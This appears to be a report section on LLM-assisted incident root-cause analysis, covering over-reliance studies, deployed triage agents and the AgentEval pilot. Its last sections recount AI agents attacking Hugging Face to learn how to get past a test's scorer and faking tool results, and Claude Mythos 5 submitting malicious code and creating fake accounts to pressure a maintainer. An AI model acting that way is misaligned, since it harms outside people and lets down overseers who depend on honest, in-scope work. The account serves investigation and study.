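*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2023) reports an early test of AI-written root causes at Microsoft. The researchers trained four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation on the company's past incidents, then interviewed the engineers who had handled 25 recent ones. For each model, the engineer picked the best of five suggestions and scored it from 1 to 5.

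The average "correctness" of these root causes was between 2.40 and 2.88, depending on the model. Counting only each owner's highest score across the four models raised the average to 3.52. But those scores are for the best of 20 suggestions, chosen by someone who knew the answer, and an engineer in the middle of an incident doesn't know it. About 70% of the owners rated the models' overall usefulness at 3 or more, though the published counts add up to 27 ratings instead of 25.

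"Correctness" here meant that a suggestion was helpful and relevant compared with the actual cause. A false suggestion can still help, as one owner remarked, by guiding an engineer towards the real cause. The shop's agent might have done this if its answer had led somebody from the payment service to the database. Two older models in the study tended to produce sentences like "There is a bug in the code", which may well be true but don't help anyone. One of them gave only 160 different answers for 2,621 incidents.

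Readability is an even weaker sign of correctness. Owners rated that model's root causes as readable as those of Davinci, an OpenAI model (3.56 for both), but less correct (1.56 compared with 2.88).

Later studies often ask similar questions. *Better Debugging* (2024) had people rate explanations of crashes for how reasonable, readable, concise and practical they were. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), ten novices rated explanations only for programs in which the models had found the fault, so they had little chance to accept a wrong one. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Adriano, 2026) used people's ratings to validate a judge model's scores for explanations of real bugs. Even if the model and the people agreed closely, the same false explanation could have persuaded both.

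### Trust in right and wrong answers

In two experiments outside debugging, researchers showed people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and counted how often they accepted each kind. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people a language model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants, who had finished school, could rarely solve the problems themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 adults yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them an AI's answer before they gave their own.

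The last column below is calculated from the other two. It gives the chance that an answer a person accepts is right, assuming half of all answers are right.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| An explanation defending the answer | 74% | 58% | 56% |
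| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 59% |
| **Kim, Vaughan and colleagues** | | | |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 46% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 49% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 52% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 51% |

In both experiments, people's acceptance of an answer was almost worthless as evidence that it was right. In the second, people who saw no explanation accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Engineers who know their system and can check its telemetry should do much better. But an engineer who judges an unfamiliar service from the agent's text alone is in much the same position as these participants.

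Palod and colleagues conclude that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they read arguments for and against the answer. Their figures don't fully support this, since people who read the model's full reasoning were right just as often overall (60.4%). Those who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones, so the arguments for and against are preferable if acting on a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the difference in how many they accepted (54% with the full reasoning, 47% with the arguments) could easily be chance.

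Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in 57%, although readers of the full reasoning judged slightly more answers correctly. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time. An engineer's rating of an AI's root-cause explanation could be misleading in the same way.

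### How a wrong explanation gets through

A coherent explanation can persuade people even when it is false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), deceptive AI explanations lowered people's accuracy at judging news headlines by 14 percentage points compared with no feedback. In the quiz experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on explanations that contained contradictions. For example, one wrong explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at over two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, which make it about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, however, and the agent's account of the slow checkout had none.

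Detail can make an explanation more credible even when most people don't read it. When an answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links to sources raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, yet people opened a link in only 28% of cases. Query names and millisecond timings in an incident report may well have a similar effect, though these experiments did not test technical detail.

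Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first idea. The students who searched a ranked list for support for their own theory did this, and Böhme and colleagues report that some bugs were hard because programmers started from a wrong hypothesis. Neither study varied the first hypothesis, so neither measured how strong the effect is. An engineer who reads an agent's answer before investigating starts from the agent's hypothesis, which may itself be the agent's first guess.

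Experts who rely too much on automated advice can abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected an error 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was wrong in only some of the 560, so the rate among cases where it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

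According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), earlier research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip their own checks most when they have a lot to attend to, as on-call engineers usually do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that an automated aid did not flag. The shop's team did both when it rolled back a harmless version and never looked at the backup.

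Hindsight bias affects reviews written after the cause is known. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event ended makes people think that ending was more likely all along. The bias may also make a vague diagnosis look better than it was. In one of the Microsoft incidents, a power loss had shut down many virtual machines, and the model's suggestion was a data centre outage affecting multiple services. Ahmed and colleagues present this as relevant and valuable. It looks nearly right to somebody who knows about the power loss, but during the incident the engineers might have learned little from it beyond what their alerts already showed.

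### Countermeasures for reviewers

According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on an AI less when they have to commit to a view before seeing its recommendation. But the medical experts also made their own estimates first, and they still gave up 38 correct judgements. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which several interventions reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. They also cite work showing that displaying the AI's confidence adjusted people's trust without improving their decisions.

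Showing reviewers the evidence has better support. In the quiz experiment, links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. When the AI's explanation appeared alongside the links, agreement with wrong answers rose to 77%. This suggests showing an engineer the traces and disk metrics before the agent's explanation, but the experiment did not test whether the order matters.

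The evidence also has to be easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer takes little effort compared with solving the problem alone. A link that opens the right graph at 14:07 makes verification easier than a paragraph describing the graph.

Nobody seems to have tested whether listing rival causes helps engineers review an incident. The exam experiment comes closest because it used arguments for and against an answer, but an argument against one answer doesn't have to name another. *JustDiag!* (2026), a root cause analysis tool, shows its user the evidence, the alternatives and the remaining uncertainty, but its developers still warn that people may trust it too much. A list of rival causes that omits the true one could also make a reviewer more confident in a wrong one.

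Asking what observation would refute the explanation is also only advice. For the shop, one such observation would be the new payment version running as fast as the old one on an otherwise idle test copy, with the same data and requests. An engineer could run that comparison without having thought of the backup, and equal times would have been a good reason to keep looking.

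## Reports from deployed systems and incident investigations

Engineers at Amazon, Atlassian and Anthropic have described how they use AI to diagnose live incidents. All three companies sell such tools or the models behind them, so they have a commercial reason to pick flattering examples. Their accounts are still useful for showing which checks busy teams use.

### A triage agent at Amazon

The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, uses an agent built on Kiro to triage alarms, deciding whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a post on Kiro's own blog, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

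According to the post, the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis named two possible causes, a software bug or the scaling of capacity, and left the on-call engineer to choose what to do. It was sensible for the agent to stop there, but this means the 13 minutes are the time it took to reach a shortlist. Somarouthu calls the diagnosis "defensible", which doesn't mean it was correct.

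The team limits the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and engineers can require approval for the rest. The agent's access to the company's cloud accounts is read-only. Every claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can rerun the query. For hard judgement calls, the agent consults models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. That seems better than taking agreement as confirmation, since the models make some of the same errors.

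Another of the team's examples includes a good causal test. An alarm looked like a capacity shortage across a whole AI model. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two groups. A general shortage should have affected every group. The agent then checked whether the two groups had unequal quotas, which exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on. According to the post, the other groups had no errors, which leaves 3.5% unaccounted for, perhaps because those errors had no matching record.

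The post mentions hundreds of corrections by engineers and thousands of completed runs. The actual error rate could be higher than that ratio, because engineers can correct only the errors they notice. The shop's team, for example, would have recorded no correction, because checkout recovered a minute after the rollback.

Unnoticed errors can also spread to later investigations. The Kiro team condenses closed tickets into an archive that the agent searches first when a new alarm arrives. If the shop did this, its archive would record that a new payment version had slowed checkout, and the agent would start from that explanation the next time checkout slowed during a backup. Somarouthu acknowledges that the learning loop has failed at least once, when the software that collects lessons accepted whatever text was pending.

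### Correlation in logs and traces

According to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026), Atlassian, which sells incident management software, correlates metrics, logs, traces and a map of its services to produce a ranked list of hypotheses about where a failure started and how it spread. When the evidence fits several causes, a list reflects the uncertainty better than a single answer. But a ranking based on correlation would probably put the 14:05 deployment near the top, and the map of services wouldn't correct this, because checkout does depend on payment.

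Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, sees the same weakness in models generally. In his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), he says AI is superhuman at observing logs and traces but still struggles to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause. Anthropic sells the model he is discussing, so this admission goes against its commercial interest and deserves more weight than praise would. But it is one engineer's experience, and it is already several months old.

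### The AgentEval pilot

Some teams use AI to diagnose their own agents. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a tool for this and a four-month pilot with 18 engineers. The tool represents a run as a graph in which each step points to the steps that use its output. A judge model scores every step from 1 to 5. When a step scores too low, the tool checks the steps that fed into it. If none of those failed, it labels the step a root cause. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to the lowest-scoring of them.

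The tool identified the root cause correctly in 72% of 150 test cases, judged against experts who agreed with one another 81% of the time. Guo and colleagues also tried searching the entire chain of earlier steps for the lowest score. This raised accuracy to 75%, but it also raised the rate of false attributions from 6% to 14% because the search picked distant steps.

Engineers in the pilot reported that investigating a wrong step three links upstream took more time than the extra accuracy saved, so the developers kept the narrower search. The figures make this plausible. If both rates refer to the same 100 failures, the wider search finds three more true causes and adds eight false leads. It saves time only if a false lead wastes less than three eighths of the time a correct diagnosis saves. However, the engineers were giving their impression, not the result of a timed comparison.

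The pilot's headline figure is a fall in the median time to identify a root cause, from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The two numbers measure different things:

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Survey of 12 engineers about 47 incidents | System logs of 156 events |
| What it covers | Total time as remembered, including communication | Time from the alert to the first change in the code |
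| Likely error | Too long | Too short, because it can miss the initial investigation |

Guo and colleagues give these warnings too. Another problem is that a code change shows only that somebody acted on a diagnosis. The shop's team rolled back the payment version ten minutes after the alert, so by a similar measure the team would have found the root cause in ten minutes.

The tool also raised 23 warnings that a new version had made an agent worse. The teams judged eight genuine, 12 borderline and three false. The paper's abstract counts all 23 as detected regressions.

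One result from the pilot is better evidence of a correct diagnosis. The tool traced 23% of a customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off part of the text the agent retrieved. The agent's failure rate started at 31%, so fixing the bug should lower it by about seven percentage points. Guo and colleagues report that the fix lowered it by eight. A wrong diagnosis would be unlikely to predict the improvement so closely, although the teams were making other changes during the same months.

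### Post-incident reviews as labels

To measure a deployed agent's accuracy, a company can usually compare the agent's answers only with the reviews that engineers write after incidents. These reviews can be wrong, and the engineers who checked OpenRCA's labels found errors in similar records. The people writing a review may also have read the agent's answer first, so the review may not be an independent check.

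Suppose a company's old agent is right about 60% of incidents. Engineers investigate half of the incidents independently and always find the true cause. For the other half, they copy the agent's answer into the review. The company then tests a new agent, which is right 90% of the time, against the same reviews.

| | Agreement with independent reviews | Agreement with copied reviews | Measured accuracy |
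|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, right 60% of the time | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| New agent, right 90% of the time | 90% | 54% | 72% |

The 54% figure holds if the two agents make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer. The new agent then matches a copied review only when both agents are right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of cases. The worse agent gets the higher measured score.

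A company can avoid some of this by recording whether the reviewers had seen the agent's diagnosis and scoring those incidents separately. It could also choose incidents at random and have an engineer write down the cause before reading the agent's diagnosis.

Knowing how often companies revise their incident reviews would help, but it would give only a lower limit on how often the reviews are wrong, because teams rarely have a reason to reopen an incident once the symptom has gone. A better estimate would come from reopening a random sample of incidents and giving the evidence to engineers who don't know the original conclusion.

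### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The explanation of one widely reported incident changed in just over a month. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test of their hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

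Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

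Their best evidence is that the agents could already compute the answer to any task, having found a way to do so within hours of starting to exchange messages. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in an unintended way. Many were also confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30–40% of the programs in the test. Such an agent would have gained much more from learning how to get past the scorer than from stealing an answer. OpenAI wasn't running this check on transcripts, but the agents' belief that it was could still have motivated them.

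The agents' stated reasons are less decisive. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. An agent could have several labels, so these counts barely distinguish the two explanations. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

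The timing of the agents' activity against Hugging Face adds little evidence about their motive. The activity dropped after the agents had failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which fits the inferred motive. But Wijk and colleagues note that many runs, including those of all the coordinators they had identified, ended by the same morning. Activity would therefore have fallen whatever the agents wanted.

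The records and the model that read them were both imperfect. Agents had faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more successful fake might have left no trace. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had described its own work deceptively. They never caught it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

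### What the investigators left open

The inferred motive explains what the agents hoped to gain, but not why they were willing to attack another company for it when many had recognised that this was outside their task. The seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

The investigators also could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. For example, they could not test whether new copies of those agents would still attack if told that nobody would check their transcripts, or if given only solvable tasks.

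An accidental experiment provides some evidence about why the agents cooperated. By 26 June, agents were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI attests that it erased these messages on 6 July, before it started the new runs. By the evening of 8 July, some of the new agents were exchanging messages too, so they didn't need the old messages to start cooperating. Training remains a possible cause, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, but this was also outside the agreed questions.

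Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* for its narrow scope and lack of experiments on the main model. One argued that the investigators needed to see what the agents had been reading when the coordination began. Another replied that root causes were out of scope. That reply is accurate, so it would be wrong to cite the investigation as having found the root cause.

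OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed its analysis, so any agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

In another investigation, researchers could run the model again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in July 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

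In its reasoning, the model concluded that the people it targeted were part of a simulation, which could explain why it attacked them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reached this conclusion on invalid grounds. If the belief was what allowed the model to attack, it should rarely have attacked when it recognised that real people would be harmed.

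The researchers ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original test and also asked it about the test's scope. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This counts against the explanation that it attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones. The idea that the people were simulated looks more like a justification for the attack than a cause of it.

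A direct question may prompt the model to consider something it ignores while working on the task, so its answer isn't conclusive evidence of what it believed during the attack.

The finding also weakens the evidence for motives that investigators infer from a model's reasoning, including the labels for the 100 OpenAI agents. The conclusion about those agents has other support, because they already had the answers they were supposedly trying to steal. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies and recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

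If the belief didn't cause the attacks, other explanations remain. According to the news site Cyber Daily, AISI had earlier reported that a configuration error left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also assumed that they didn't need to forbid the models to manipulate people. If all 43 runs had the same faulty task, the fault wasn't enough to cause an attack by itself, because 34 runs stayed within the test, but it could still have been necessary. Replaying the runs with a solvable task, and separately with an explicit prohibition on manipulation, would test each explanation.

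Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Comparing old and new models can't settle this if training and awareness changed together, but a more realistic replay might. If the newer models no longer suspected a test and still rarely attacked, training would be the better explanation. If the attacks returned, that would point to awareness.
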